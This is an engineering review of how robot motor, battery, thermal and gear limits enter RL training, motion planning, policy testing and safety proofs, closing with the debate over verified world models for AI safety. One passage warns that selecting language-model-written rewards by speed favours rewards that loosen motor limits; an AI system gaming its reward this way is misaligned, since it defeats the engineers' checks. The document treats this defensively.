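*ECO* compared an energy constraint with an energy penalty on the small humanoid BRUCE. The constraint limited mechanical work to 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. In ten 10-second runs on the real robot at about 0.12 m/s, the constrained policy used 1.7 watts and the penalised policy used 3.9 watts.

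The researchers tried nine penalty weights. Low weights saved little energy, and high ones made the robot fall. With the Lagrange multiplier, three learning rates spanning a factor of 100 all brought energy use close to the budget in simulation. But the engineer still has to choose the budget, and the researchers had to search values from 20 to 100 joules to choose theirs.

The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot can begin learning to walk before the penalty on energy use becomes large. A gradually increasing penalty, like the one in Bjelonic and colleagues' work, might have narrowed the gap, but *ECO* compares its method only with fixed penalty weights.

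More constraints made training harder. With five constraints instead of two, the simulated robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms tested kept collisions between the robot's limbs within the allowed limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) makes a similar objection to methods that need a separate cost estimate for each constraint. Kim and colleagues reduced the computation by using one network to estimate all the costs, and they trained successfully with 11 constraints. But most of their robots had four legs, and *ECO* suggests that a humanoid has fewer workable motions because its area of support is smaller.

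Panchal and colleagues compared penalties, barriers and termination on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Their method, DeCap, starts applying a termination probability at 70% of each limit. The table shows how often at least one upper-body joint exceeded its acceleration limit, and the reward for following the commanded velocity.

| Method | Steps over the limit | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothness penalty | 7.90% | 39.0 |
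| Stronger smoothness penalty | 0.15% | 36.0 |
| Logarithmic barrier | 0.89% | 32.0 |
| CaT | 0.31% | 34.2 |
| DeCap | 0.10% | 35.0 |

The stronger penalty adds a term for changes in how fast the commands change. It did better than both older constraint methods on both measures, so a constraint method isn't always better than a good penalty.

The comparison with CaT is also uneven. Panchal and colleagues gave DeCap separate limits for the arms and legs but trained CaT with the leg limits everywhere, so its acceleration limit for the arms was 600 rad/s² instead of 20. DeCap without the early warning is a fairer baseline. Adding the warning reduced the upper-body action rate from 0.83 to 0.65, a smaller improvement than the one over CaT, whose rate was 1.63. On the real robot, DeCap made the arms much smoother than the stronger penalty did, but the legs' action rate was practically the same.

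Starting at 70% of the limit makes sense for smoothness but not for a motor's maximum torque. For the example knee, it would discourage any torque above 38 N·m. At 46 N·m, with DeCap's settings for the legs, each step would reduce the policy's future reward by 19%. Starting at 50% of each limit made training collapse in Panchal and colleagues' tests.

These studies don't establish a best algorithm. Kim and colleagues found a modified barrier better than P3O, *ECO* found a Lagrange multiplier better than P3O or an ordinary barrier, and Panchal and colleagues preferred their form of termination. Each team tuned its own method and adapted the competing ones. The choice of limit, and whether it applies at every step or on average, probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

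### Rewards written by language models

In *DrEureka* (2024), a language model writes both the reward function and the ranges for domain randomisation. On real terrain, a four-legged robot trained this way moved 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed setup. The method also produced a policy for balancing on a yoga ball, a task with no existing setup.

Good results on a real robot show that a generated reward can work, but not that it protects the motors. A request for speed alone leaves out heat, gear loads and battery current, so the engineer has to include limits on them in the instructions, preferably as numbers with units. An instruction such as "avoid high torque" leaves both the threshold and the weight up to the language model.

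Even a correct threshold can allow the 10 N·m excess in the opening example if the penalty's weight is too small. If a program chooses among several generated rewards by how fast the simulated robot runs, it will tend to select the ones that restrain the motors least. The engineer should therefore put the motor limits in the simulator, where the generated reward code can't change them, and measure violations separately from the reward.

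### Matching the method to the limit

A good starting point is to copy what happens on the real machine. A motor at its voltage limit produces less torque, so the simulator should clip the torque. A battery protection circuit may shut the robot down, so the simulated episode should end when the circuit would trip. Heat and wear build up gradually, so the simulator should penalize every step that adds to them.

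| Limit | Recommended place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Torque-speed envelope | Clipping, with a small penalty on the excess command | The motor cannot exceed it, and the penalty discourages saturated commands |
| Shared power | Battery model in the simulator, a penalty near the cutoff, and termination at shutdown | Voltage drops first, then protection stops the robot |
| Total energy use | Average constraint with a Lagrange multiplier | Endurance depends on the total, so brief peaks are acceptable |
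| Heat | Penalty on warming or predicted final temperature, with derating in the clipping step | Temperature barely changes within an episode |
| Gradual wear | Penalty on estimated damage per step | Damage accumulates without a sharp boundary |
| Gear overload | Penalty as the load rises, with probabilistic termination above the limit | One impact can break the gear, and an average would hide it |
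| Smoothness | Penalty, or per-step limits where a body part must stay steady | Slightly rough motion is usually harmless, and strict limits can block useful movements |

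## Checking a planned motion before it runs

Before a planned motion runs on a robot, an engineer can calculate the torque it needs at every joint and compare that torque with what the motors, battery and gears can deliver. This check works for motions from any source, including a planner, an animator or a policy trained without motor limits.

### The procedure

1. Sample the motion about once a millisecond, recording each joint's angle, speed and acceleration.
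2. Compute the joint torques by inverse dynamics, which solves the equation of motion for torque instead of acceleration: τ = M(q) q̈ + h(q, q̇) − J(q)ᵀ f.
3. Convert them to the motor's side of the gears. With gear ratio N, efficiency η and rotor inertia J_r, the motor turns at N q̇ and needs a torque of τ/(ηN) + J_r N q̈ to drive the joint. For braking, the first term becomes ητ/N. If the mass matrix already includes the rotor inertia, leave out the second term.
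4. Compare every sample with the torque-speed envelope, using separate limits for driving and braking.
5. At every sample, add up the mechanical power and winding heat of all the joints, plus the idle draw. Compare the total with the battery's limits, work out how far the voltage sags, and repeat step 4 at that voltage.
6. Compute each motor's root-mean-square torque over the whole cycle, including rests. Compare it with the continuous torque and use the thermal equation to predict the temperature.
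7. Compare the highest torque on each gear with its peak rating, and the cubic mean with its rating for average load.
8. Express every margin as a percentage of its limit, and report the smallest one with its joint and time.

The conversion in step 3 also affects the heat calculation. According to Ségas and colleagues, the calf motors of the Unitree Go2 drive through an extra gear ratio of about 1.917. A given joint torque therefore produces only 27% as much winding heat in a calf motor as in a hip motor.

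Step 7 can fail even when every motor test passes. *The MIT Humanoid Robot* (Chignoli, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which the gearbox of the robot's larger actuator reached its mechanical limit at 68 N·m, before the motor began to saturate.

### One motion on the example knee

Suppose the example knee swings a leg with a total inertia of 0.6 kg·m², including the rotor. At the hardest moment it turns at 22 rad/s and accelerates at 60 rad/s², while gravity adds 15 N·m. It needs

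0.6 × 60 + 15 = 51 N·m

A planned motion that needs 51 N·m at 22 rad/s passes the box limit, which caps torque at 54 N·m and speed at 26.7 rad/s. But at 22 rad/s, the real motor can produce only 4.5 × (48 − 1.8 × 22) = 37.8 N·m from its 48-volt supply. It would need 50.9 volts to produce 51 N·m.

The table shows what happens when the engineer stretches the whole motion in time.

| Duration | Supply (V) | Speed (rad/s) | Torque needed (N·m) | Torque available (N·m) | Result |
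|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 48 | 22.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | Fails |
| 6% longer | 48 | 20.8 | 47.0 | 47.9 | Passes |
| 6% longer | 42 | 20.8 | 47.0 | 20.9 | Fails |
| 20% longer | 42 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 40.5 | Passes |

The supply can drop to 42 volts even with a full battery. Chignoli and colleagues calculate the voltage under load as

V = ½ (V_oc + √(V_oc² − 4 P R_b))

where P is the total power drawn, and V_oc and R_b are the battery's no-load voltage and resistance, as before. At the slower pace, one knee draws 1,250 watts. If both knees make the movement together, the 0.1-ohm battery used earlier sags to about 42 volts. Even one knee would pull it down to 45.2 volts, which leaves 35.5 N·m, so the pass in the second row holds only for an ideal supply. If the number under the root is negative, the battery can't deliver that much power at any voltage. For this battery, that happens above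 5,760 watts.

The example assumes a lossless gear. If the gear were 85% efficient, delivering 47 N·m at the joint would require the motor to produce the equivalent of about 55 N·m there, more than its current limit allows.

Repeating the motion may also overheat the motor. If the motion's root-mean-square torque is 27 N·m, it exceeds the knee's continuous limit of 19.8 N·m by 36%, and repeating it without a break takes the motor past 85 °C in about six minutes. Staying within the limit requires about 0.9 seconds of rest at zero torque for each second of motion. Heat is therefore the tightest constraint on continuous repetition, while a single swing on an ideal supply is most constrained by the torque-speed check, which it passes with a 1.8% margin.

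Machine Design, an engineering trade magazine, warns that the hottest part of a winding can exceed its temperature limit even when the root-mean-square point lies inside the motor's continuous range. If the example knee works at full current for 5 seconds of every minute, its root-mean-square torque is only 15.6 N·m and its average temperature settles at about 59 °C. But each burst could heat the copper by about another 40 °C before the heat spreads into the housing.

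### Time scaling

The engineer doesn't have to repeat the inverse dynamics for each new duration. Hollerbach (1983), in *Dynamic Scaling of Manipulator Trajectories*, identified a property of robot arms that makes it possible to test a plan against torque limits and correct its speed without a complete recalculation. If a motion takes c times as long, every speed falls by a factor of c and every acceleration by c². The forces that moving links exert on one another depend on products of speeds, so they also fall by c². Gravity does not change. With g for the gravity torque, the new torque is

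τ_new = (τ − g)/c² + g

For the knee, c = 1.06 gives 36/1.124 + 15 = 47.0 N·m. (Viscous friction, if present, falls by c, and Coulomb friction stays the same.)

The 6% slowdown reduces the torque needed by only 8%, but it raises the torque available by 27%, because back-EMF uses up less of the supply voltage. On the sloping part of the envelope, a small reduction in speed can therefore bring a motion within the torque limit even if it originally exceeded that limit by a wide margin. On the flat part, slowing down reduces the torque needed but doesn't raise the torque available.

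Slowing a motion down doesn't always bring it within the motor's limits. If gravity alone requires more than the motor's continuous torque, the motor still overheats when the slower motion is repeated without rest. When gravity helps accelerate a limb downward, the motor has to hold back more of the limb's weight to move it more slowly. A robot also can't perform a jump in slow motion, because gravity determines the time in the air for a given take-off speed. At half that speed, the robot rises only a quarter as high.

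### Finding the fastest motion along a path

If a motion exceeds a limit at only one moment, slowing the whole motion wastes time. When a robot arm has to follow a fixed path, such as a weld seam, a planner can instead set the speed separately at each point.

Let s be the position along the path, ṡ the speed along it and s̈ the acceleration. The joint torques then take the form

τ = a(s) s̈ + b(s) ṡ² + c(s)

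where a, b and c follow from the robot's dynamics and the shape of the path. The planner needs only one speed profile, however many joints the robot has.

Bobrow, Dubowsky and Gibson published an early solution in 1985. The fastest profile is bang-bang, so their method searches for the points where full acceleration changes to full braking. According to *A New Approach to Time-Optimal Path Parameterization based on Reachability Analysis* (Pham and Pham, 2017), finding these switch points is hard to program and is the main cause of failure.

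Pham and Pham's own method, TOPP-RA, avoids the search. It divides the path into short segments and makes two passes:

1. Starting from the end, it works backward and finds, for each point, the range of speeds from which the robot can still finish without breaking a limit.
2. Starting from the beginning, it chooses the greatest acceleration at each point that keeps the next speed within that range.

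Each step requires only small linear programs, which computers solve quickly. TOPP-RA solved every problem in tests on random paths, while a program that searches for switch points failed on some problems with many limits. For a simulated 50-joint legged robot swaying on two uneven steps, TOPP-RA took 0.45 seconds and the older approach took 4.5 seconds.

The method needs convex constraints, which means that any mixture of two allowed combinations of acceleration and squared speed must also be allowed. Fixed torque limits satisfy this, but Pham and Pham say that torque limits with viscous friction do not. The sloping part of a motor's envelope causes the same problem. For the example knee at 48 volts, it reads

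τ + 8.1 ω ≤ 216

and the term 8.1ω has the same form as viscous friction. A planner that uses standard TOPP-RA with fixed torque limits is therefore still checking against a box.

TOPP-RA works with squared speed, so the engineer can get around this by replacing ω with (ω₀² + ω²)/(2ω₀), where ω₀ is a typical speed for the motion. This expression is never smaller than ω, so the simplified limit never allows more torque than the original. With ω₀ = 20 rad/s, it gives 22.1 rad/s for a speed of 22 and 24.4 for a speed of 24, which reduces usable torque by 0.8 and 3.2 N·m respectively.

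A time-optimal plan has no margin, because the robot is always at one or more of its limits. Any error in the model can make the plan impossible to follow.

### Planning to a temperature limit

When a factory robot repeats the same cycle for years, heat can limit its speed more than peak torque does. Guilbert, Joly and Wieber (2008), in *Optimization of complex robot applications under real physical limitations*, looked for the fastest cycle that keeps a Stäubli RX90 arm below a maximum temperature. They predicted each joint's final temperature from its mean squared torque and mean squared speed, which represent winding heat and gear friction. Because the casings enclose the actuators in pairs, the model also includes the heat each actuator receives from its neighbour. To fit the model, they ran 100 different motions and measured the temperature after six hours of each. The average prediction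 error was 5%.

With a temperature limit instead of a torque limit, switching between full acceleration and full braking is no longer optimal. For one horizontal axis, the best speed profile is

q̇(t) = A sinh(√r t) + B cosh(√r t) + D

where A, B and D depend on the distance and duration. The constant r grows with viscous friction and with the heat that speed itself produces. If r is close to zero, the speed follows a parabola and the acceleration falls steadily from start to finish, as in the heat-saving block move described earlier. A larger r flattens the top of the curve, because friction makes high speeds expensive.

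The choice of limit affected cycle time more than the shape of the motion profile did. In a pick-and-place task, each cycle took 6.52 seconds with the manufacturer's settings. Guilbert and colleagues reduced this to 3.89 seconds by tuning a standard profile of accelerating, cruising and braking to the temperature limit, and to 3.72 seconds with the optimal profile. They describe the optimal profiles as 5 to 10% faster than classical ones, but their cycle times show gains of 2 to 4% over the tuned profile.

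In a simpler swing, the arm's final temperature came within 3% of the limit. But its torque oscillated in a way the model had not predicted, because the acceleration jumped at the start and end of the motion and made the structure vibrate. A planned motion can therefore cause vibration even if it passes every thermal and torque check.

This approach assumes that the cycle repeats for hours. For single moves, *Generation of Point to Point Trajectories for Robotic Manipulators Under Electro-Mechanical Constraints* plans trajectories that run the motors outside their continuous range to save time, and includes the actuators' dynamics and limits in the optimisation.

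A climbing robot has no fixed cycle, and its motors constantly work against gravity and grip the surface. In *Thermally constrained motor operation for a climbing robot*, Trujillo and Cutkosky (2009) estimated the motor's winding temperature from its current and measured case temperature. Their controller then let the robot climb as fast as the winding's temperature limit allowed, replacing cautious fixed limits on peak and average current.

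### Planning a humanoid's jump

Jumps are harder to plan because the robot has no fixed path and the planner must also solve for the ground forces. Planners often simplify the robot to its centre of mass, its total angular momentum and the positions of its joints. This model leaves out joint torques, so the planner can't enforce a motor limit directly.

Chignoli and colleagues added the limits for the MIT Humanoid, a design for a 21 kg robot 0.7 metres tall. They found that the ground forces account for most of the joint torque during take-off, and used the approximation

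τ ≈ −Jᵀ f

which leaves out gravity on the legs and the torque needed to accelerate them. Their planner keeps this torque within a straight-line approximation of each motor's measured torque-speed curve. In the take-off they plotted, a standard planner exceeded the actuator limits and the new one respected them. Across five jumps and flips, the new planner took 28% longer on average, at 3 to 9 seconds per motion.

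The approximation works only while the foot pushes on the ground. In the worked example, where the knee swings with the foot in the air, it would predict zero torque instead of 51 N·m. Chignoli and colleagues therefore needed their second check, a simulation that included the full equations of motion, rotor inertia, torque-speed limits and battery voltage sag. Torques in the simulated front flip almost never exceeded the limits.

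Their battery calculation, though, divides each joint's mechanical power by an efficiency, so a motor holding a crouch appears to draw no power. When a joint brakes, the printed formula credits the battery with more energy than the joint absorbed. Adding winding heat to mechanical power, as in step 5, avoids both errors.

They called the motions almost certainly ready for hardware, provided that the inertias, ground contact and state estimates were accurate. The paper contains no hardware test, and jumps often go wrong because one of those three assumptions fails. More recently, *Humanoid Robot Acrobatics Utilizing Complete Articulated Rigid Body Dynamics* (2025) planned leaps, flips and twisting jumps with the robot's full dynamics, which removes the need for the ground-force approximation. Its demonstrations are also in simulation.

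### Errors that a passing check can miss

The slowed knee motion passed at 48 volts with 0.85 N·m to spare, and several ordinary errors are larger than that.

The first is a violation between two samples. The knee accelerates at 53 rad/s², and each extra rad/s reduces its available torque by 8.1 N·m, so the margin disappears within 2 milliseconds. Sampling at a policy's 50 steps per second would leave gaps of 20 milliseconds, in which the available torque can fall by almost 9 N·m. TOPP-RA can also miss violations between samples because it enforces limits only at its grid points. Pham and Pham show that the largest violation shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing. In a second version that also tests the far end of each segment, it shrinks with the square of the spacing, but the 50-joint example took four times as long. With either version, the engineer should check the finished plan on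 a finer grid than the planner used.

An unknown payload is usually worse. Half a kilogram on the foot, 0.35 metres from the knee, adds up to 5 N·m. When Guilbert and colleagues put a 6 kg load on their arm, the fastest pick-and-place cycle within the temperature limit rose from 3.89 to 4.66 seconds. Their software found the slower cycle from measured torques and speeds, without being told about the load, but it needed about 400 cycles of practice. TOPP-RA can instead require each limit to hold for a whole range of masses or friction coefficients, at the price of a slower motion. (A proof that covers every payload in a range is a matter for the next section.)

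Contact forces are uncertain even when the robot's mass is known. A robot standing on two feet can divide its weight between them in many ways without changing its motion. If the motion was planned for an even split but one leg carries 60% of the weight, the ground force on that leg and the knee torque it causes are 20% higher than planned. Landing forces are even harder to predict because the peak depends on the stiffness of the ground and the exact angle of the foot. A plan should therefore pass the check under several plausible force distributions.

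Finally, a feedback controller adds to the planned torque to correct errors. With a stiffness of 60 N·m/rad, an error of only 0.8° uses up the knee's whole margin. Once the motor saturates, the joint falls further behind and the controller commands even more torque. Guarino Lo Bianco and Gerelli (2011), in *Online Trajectory Scaling for Manipulators Subject to High-Order Kinematic and Dynamic Constraints*, point out that model errors and measurement noise can push a robot past its limits even if the plan stayed within them. They rescale the motion while it runs, so that the arm slows down along its path instead of leaving it. A jumping robot can't slow down in this way, so it needs a reserve of torque from the start, sized from the tracking errors recorded in earlier runs.

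### Checking a learned policy

A plan is a fixed list of positions and speeds, but a policy computes each command from sensor readings, so a push, a loose stone or a weaker battery changes every torque that follows. Checking one rollout (a single run of the policy) therefore covers only the motion made in that run.

Suppose a policy breaks a motor limit in 5% of its runs. One rollout will look fine 95% of the time, and the engineer needs 59 independent rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If all n rollouts pass, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

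p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 95% after one rollout, 26% after ten and 1% after 300. Even 1% may be too high, because a robot that runs for an hour, the equivalent of 180 rollouts of 20 seconds each, would have an 84% chance of at least one violation.

These figures apply only to conditions like those tested. If a heavy payload, a low battery and a hot motor each occur independently in a tenth of the rollouts, all three coincide in only one rollout in a thousand. Testing that combination deliberately is more efficient, as is testing slopes, pushes and the fastest commands. Ségas and colleagues took this approach to validate their thermal model. After fitting it, they recorded 21 more runs, about 39 hours in total, with three kinds of controller and payloads of up to 10 kg, some off-centre. They set aside twelve of these runs and scored them only once, with the final model.

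If the simulator clips torque, step 4 always passes because the applied torque never exceeds the envelope. The engineer should therefore also log the commanded torque and check how often, and for how long, the motor falls short of it. Brief shortfalls may be harmless if the robot still completes the task with the limits on.

For each limit, the engineer should record the smallest margin across all the rollouts, not the average, and the conditions that produced it. Retraining can change the policy's motions even if its reward stays the same, so the engineer should repeat all the rollouts for each new version.

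## What a safety proof covers when the model omits a limit

A safety proof can cover infinitely many runs, while rollouts cover only the runs that someone has tried. But the proof applies only to the robot that the model describes.

Suppose the model is

ẋ = f(x, u, w),  u in U,  w in W

where x is the robot's state, u the controller's command and w a disturbance, such as a push or an unknown payload. U contains the commands that the motors can carry out, and W the disturbances that the designer allows for. To prove the controller safe, the designer shows that no permitted starting state and no sequence of disturbances in W leads to a bad state, such as a collision. Most proofs do this with an invariant set, a set of acceptable states that the robot never has to leave. For every state in the set, some command in U must keep the robot inside, whatever disturbance in W occurs.

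### The direction of the error

If W is too large, the designer has to allow for pushes that never happen, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary, but the proof still holds for the real machine. If U is too large, the command that keeps the robot safe may be one its motors can't carry out, in which case the proof holds for the model but not for the real machine. This is the same as the relaxation argument, with a proof in place of an optimiser.

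A robot moving at 4 m/s starts braking 1.2 metres from a wall. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a its deceleration. If the model assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 1.0 metre, and the proof holds with 0.2 metres to spare. If hot or underpowered actuators deliver only 5 m/s², the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop and hits the wall at 2 m/s.

Now suppose the obstacle is a person who walks towards the robot at up to 1 m/s, and the brakes work as modelled. The person covers 0.5 metres while the robot stops, so the robot needs a margin of 1.5 metres. A designer who assumes a walking speed of 2 m/s will require 2.0 metres, which wastes half a metre of space but doesn't endanger the person.

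A quantity can improve safety in one proof and threaten it in another. Motor torque helps a robot stop, but in a proof that a malfunctioning arm can't crush a hand, torque is the danger, so overstating it is cautious. If a quantity has both effects, the model needs a range that contains its true value.

### A shutdown that the model cannot represent

In the stopping example, a state is a position and a speed, so "every state" means every position and speed. The proof therefore contains no case in which a motor is too hot.

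Suppose a motor reaches its shutdown temperature 0.2 seconds after the robot starts to brake. By then the robot has slowed to 2.4 m/s and is 0.56 metres from the wall. A wheeled robot rolls into the wall at nearly that speed, and a legged one probably falls.

The model needs to include winding temperature as a state. The shutdown could instead be added to W as a disturbance that can happen at any time, but then the proof would fail, because nobody can prove that a moving robot without separate brakes will stop with no motor torque. A stop from 4 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 0.8 seconds. Full current for that long would warm the copper windings of the example knee motor, when already hot, by about 9 °C. If the robot travels at 4 m/s only while every winding is at least 10 °C below its shutdown temperature, the motors will keep working until it stops.

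### Torque limits for every possible payload

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach, given everything the designer doesn't know. Michaux, Holmes and colleagues (2023), in *Can't Touch This*, use it in a planner for robot arms called ARMOUR. The masses and inertias of the arm and its payload may lie anywhere within known ranges. The planner works as follows:

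1. It starts from a continuous family of trajectories, each of which ends with the arm at rest.
2. It computes a set containing every torque that the controller might need to follow each trajectory, for every payload in the range.
3. It computes the space that the arm could sweep through, including tracking errors.
4. It picks a trajectory for which the torques stay within their limits and the swept space contains no obstacle.
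5. While the arm moves, it looks for the next trajectory. If it finds none in time, the arm completes the stop at the end of the current one, which the planner has already checked.

*Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* describes an earlier planner that also ended every trajectory with a braking manoeuvre. The planner's reachable sets cover whole intervals of time, so checking them can't miss a violation between two samples.

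A one-joint case shows what the uncertainty costs. Suppose an arm holds a mass of between 1.2 and 5.2 kg at a horizontal distance of 0.5 metres, and ignore the arm's own weight. With an upward acceleration of 4k rad/s², where k is the planner's choice between −1 and 1, the torque is

τ = m (4.9 + k)

If the joint's limit is 30 N·m, the planner has to allow for a mass of 5.2 kg, so it can't choose a k above 0.86. Once the mass is known to be between 3.0 and 3.4 kg, the torque stays below 21 N·m and the planner can choose any k. ARMOUR's successors handle products of an uncertain quantity, such as the mass, and a chosen one, such as k, with polynomial zonotopes, which are sets described by polynomials whose variables run from −1 to 1. The planner can fix the variable for k and still keep the whole range of masses.

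Zhang, Zhou and Vasudevan (2025), in *Provably-Safe, Online System Identification*, use ARMOUR to narrow the range safely. Their seven-joint arm picks up a dumbbell, makes movements that reveal its mass and inertia, and computes bounds guaranteed to contain the true values, provided the torque sensors' errors stay within a stated limit. The dumbbells weighed 1.8 to 3.6 kg, and four of the five exceeded the 2 kg that the manufacturer allows for continuous motion over the arm's full range. In the experiments, methods without such bounds exceeded torque limits, hit obstacles or misplaced dumbbells.

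The guarantee covers "all the limits of the robot", but the model gives each joint one fixed torque range and one fixed speed range. That is a box limit. The proof holds for the machine only if the motors can reach every part of the box they use, and it contains no temperature or battery. The envelope would be easy to add. For the example knee, with τ_max and ω_max as the largest torque and speed in an interval of time, the planner could require

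τ_max + 8.1 ω_max ≤ 4.5 V_min

where V_min is the lowest bus voltage it has to allow for.

*Serving Time*, by Brei, Michaux and colleagues (2023), extends ARMOUR to a tray with a loose cup on it, so it also has to account for uncertain friction. Only friction keeps the cup in place, so a model that overestimates friction fails in the same way as one that overestimates motor strength. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the cup slides if a level tray brakes at more than 4.9 m/s², however strong the arm is.

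### Barrier functions with limited motors

A control barrier function works one moment at a time. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −α h

for some positive constant α. This is the rule that Disney's Olaf used as a reward penalty for motor heat, but here a filter enforces it while the robot runs. At every step, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies the rule, so the designer doesn't have to verify the policy.

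For the robot approaching a wall at distance p, a natural choice is

h = p − v²/(2a)

which is the distance left over after a full stop. If the robot brakes at b m/s², then

ḣ = −v (1 − b/a)

At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the rule requires the braking deceleration b to be at least a, the assumed 8 m/s². Brakes that deliver 8 m/s² just meet this requirement. If they deliver only 5 m/s², ḣ equals −0.375v, and the robot leaves the safe set however much braking the filter commands.

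A function is a valid barrier only for a particular set of motor limits, and the definition in *SafeSpace* (2026) includes that set. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) says that verifying a function's validity is "notoriously challenging", especially for nonlinear systems with tight limits. *Braking within Barriers* (2025), which is about vehicles, distinguishes the region where a user wants the vehicle to stay from the region where its limited brakes can keep it.

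Backup barrier functions check safety by simulation instead of searching for a formula. As *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) explains, the designer supplies a small set of states that the robot can certainly stay in, such as standing still, and a backup controller that keeps it there, such as full braking. The filter simulates the backup controller from the present state. If the robot reaches the small set in time in this simulation without breaking a constraint, the present state is safe. The simulation has to use the weakest brakes the robot might have.

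Barriers can also conflict with each other. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) states that a single permitted command must satisfy all of them at once. In the example knee, a stop may need 30 amperes while a thermal barrier allows only 11, so no current satisfies both barriers even though each is valid alone. The designer has to prevent this conflict in advance by making a hot robot travel more slowly.

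The standard definition also assumes a fixed set of allowed commands, but a motor's available torque depends on its speed. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to constraints that depend on both state and command.

Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, treat the torque limits of a simulated seven-joint arm as soft constraints, with a penalty designed to recover a solution within the limits whenever one exists. If none exists, the safety filter can request more torque than the motor can produce. A real motor would then deliver less than requested, and the proof that the arm stays in its safe set would no longer apply at that moment.

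### Assumptions that the robot can check

A designer can turn the false proof about the wall into a true one by stating what it needs. With a delay t before braking starts and a margin d, the robot stops in time if

v t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

At 4 m/s and 1.2 metres, a delay of 20 milliseconds and a deceleration of 7.2 m/s² are just sufficient. The complete claim might then rest on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Check while the robot runs |
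|---|---|
| Deceleration of at least 7.2 m/s² | Compare measured with assumed deceleration during braking |
| Delay of at most 20 ms | Time stamps on commands and responses |
| Bus voltage of at least 42 V | Voltage sensor |
| Windings at least 10 °C below shutdown | Temperature sensor and thermal model |
| Payload of at most 3 kg | Motor torque while standing still |

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives such checks from the proof itself. The verified claim has the form

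A → [α\*] S

This means that if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety condition S holds after any number of repetitions of α. Each repetition is a decision by the controller followed by the resulting motion. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that ModelPlex produces a formula the robot can evaluate as it runs to check whether the model could have moved from the last measured state to the present one. A theorem guarantees that safety carries over to the robot as long as the formula holds. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors check both the controller's decisions and the behaviour of the physical system, so they can also safeguard an unverified controller.

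In the stopping robot's model, speed falls by at least 0.144 m/s in every 20 milliseconds of braking. Weak brakes reduce it by only 0.100 m/s in that time. Sensor noise can easily hide this difference, so the monitor may need a tenth of a second to detect it reliably. The alarm is then correct but too late, because the robot has travelled nearly 0.4 metres and would have to brake at 7.4 m/s² to stop in time, which is even harder than before.

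The robot therefore has to detect weak brakes before it needs them. Voltage and temperature give some warning, and the robot can measure its deceleration directly by braking briefly in open space. If the result is 5 m/s², the same formula limits its speed to about 3.3 m/s.

The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the motors are weak, the fallback should need little torque from them, as with a spring-applied brake. A legged robot can short-circuit its motor windings, which makes the motors resist motion without battery power. Setting the voltage to zero in the motor equation gives the example knee a drag of 8.1 N·m per rad/s. Under a load of 27 N·m, the knee then folds at 3.3 rad/s, and the robot sinks to the ground in about half a second instead of collapsing. This works only if the drive can still connect the windings after a shutdown, so that condition belongs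 on the list of assumptions too.

### The dispute over verified world models

Some researchers want to base the safety of AI in general on proofs of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a dangerous AI system should come with a world model, a formal definition of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, overstate the range of possible outcomes.

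They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because conditions change and testers miss things. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. And every approach to safety rests on assumptions that may be wrong, but a world model at least makes them explicit. They also want monitors that check the assumptions during operation and switch to a backup system that assumes less.

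If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in that model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour, so guaranteeing a 99% chance of staying safe for that hour requires an ε of about one in 18 million. That limit on the error rate must also hold for the motions that optimisation produces.

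The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea since 2024, at first focusing on controlling physical systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved so quickly that training specialised ones was no longer worthwhile. The agency cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, the first application was cybersecurity, with robots among the possible later ones, according to programme director Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much less work to produce, and writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which is where a missing motor limit would be.

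Building the models is still the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research vision in which AI agents learn models that people can analyse formally and that help detect deviations.

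Critics argue that a proof concerns symbols and cannot show that those symbols include everything that matters. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. The essay also argues that guaranteeing that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, without defects or hidden changes, would require continuous physical inspection. For example, a robot that matched the proof when it was new no longer matches it once its gears have worn.

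The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but calls some proposed biological models wildly beyond present science. One reader of the essay objected that it attacks broader claims than Dalrymple and colleagues made. In the reader's example, they proposed preventing a machine from making certain known pathogens, not proving arbitrary DNA harmless.

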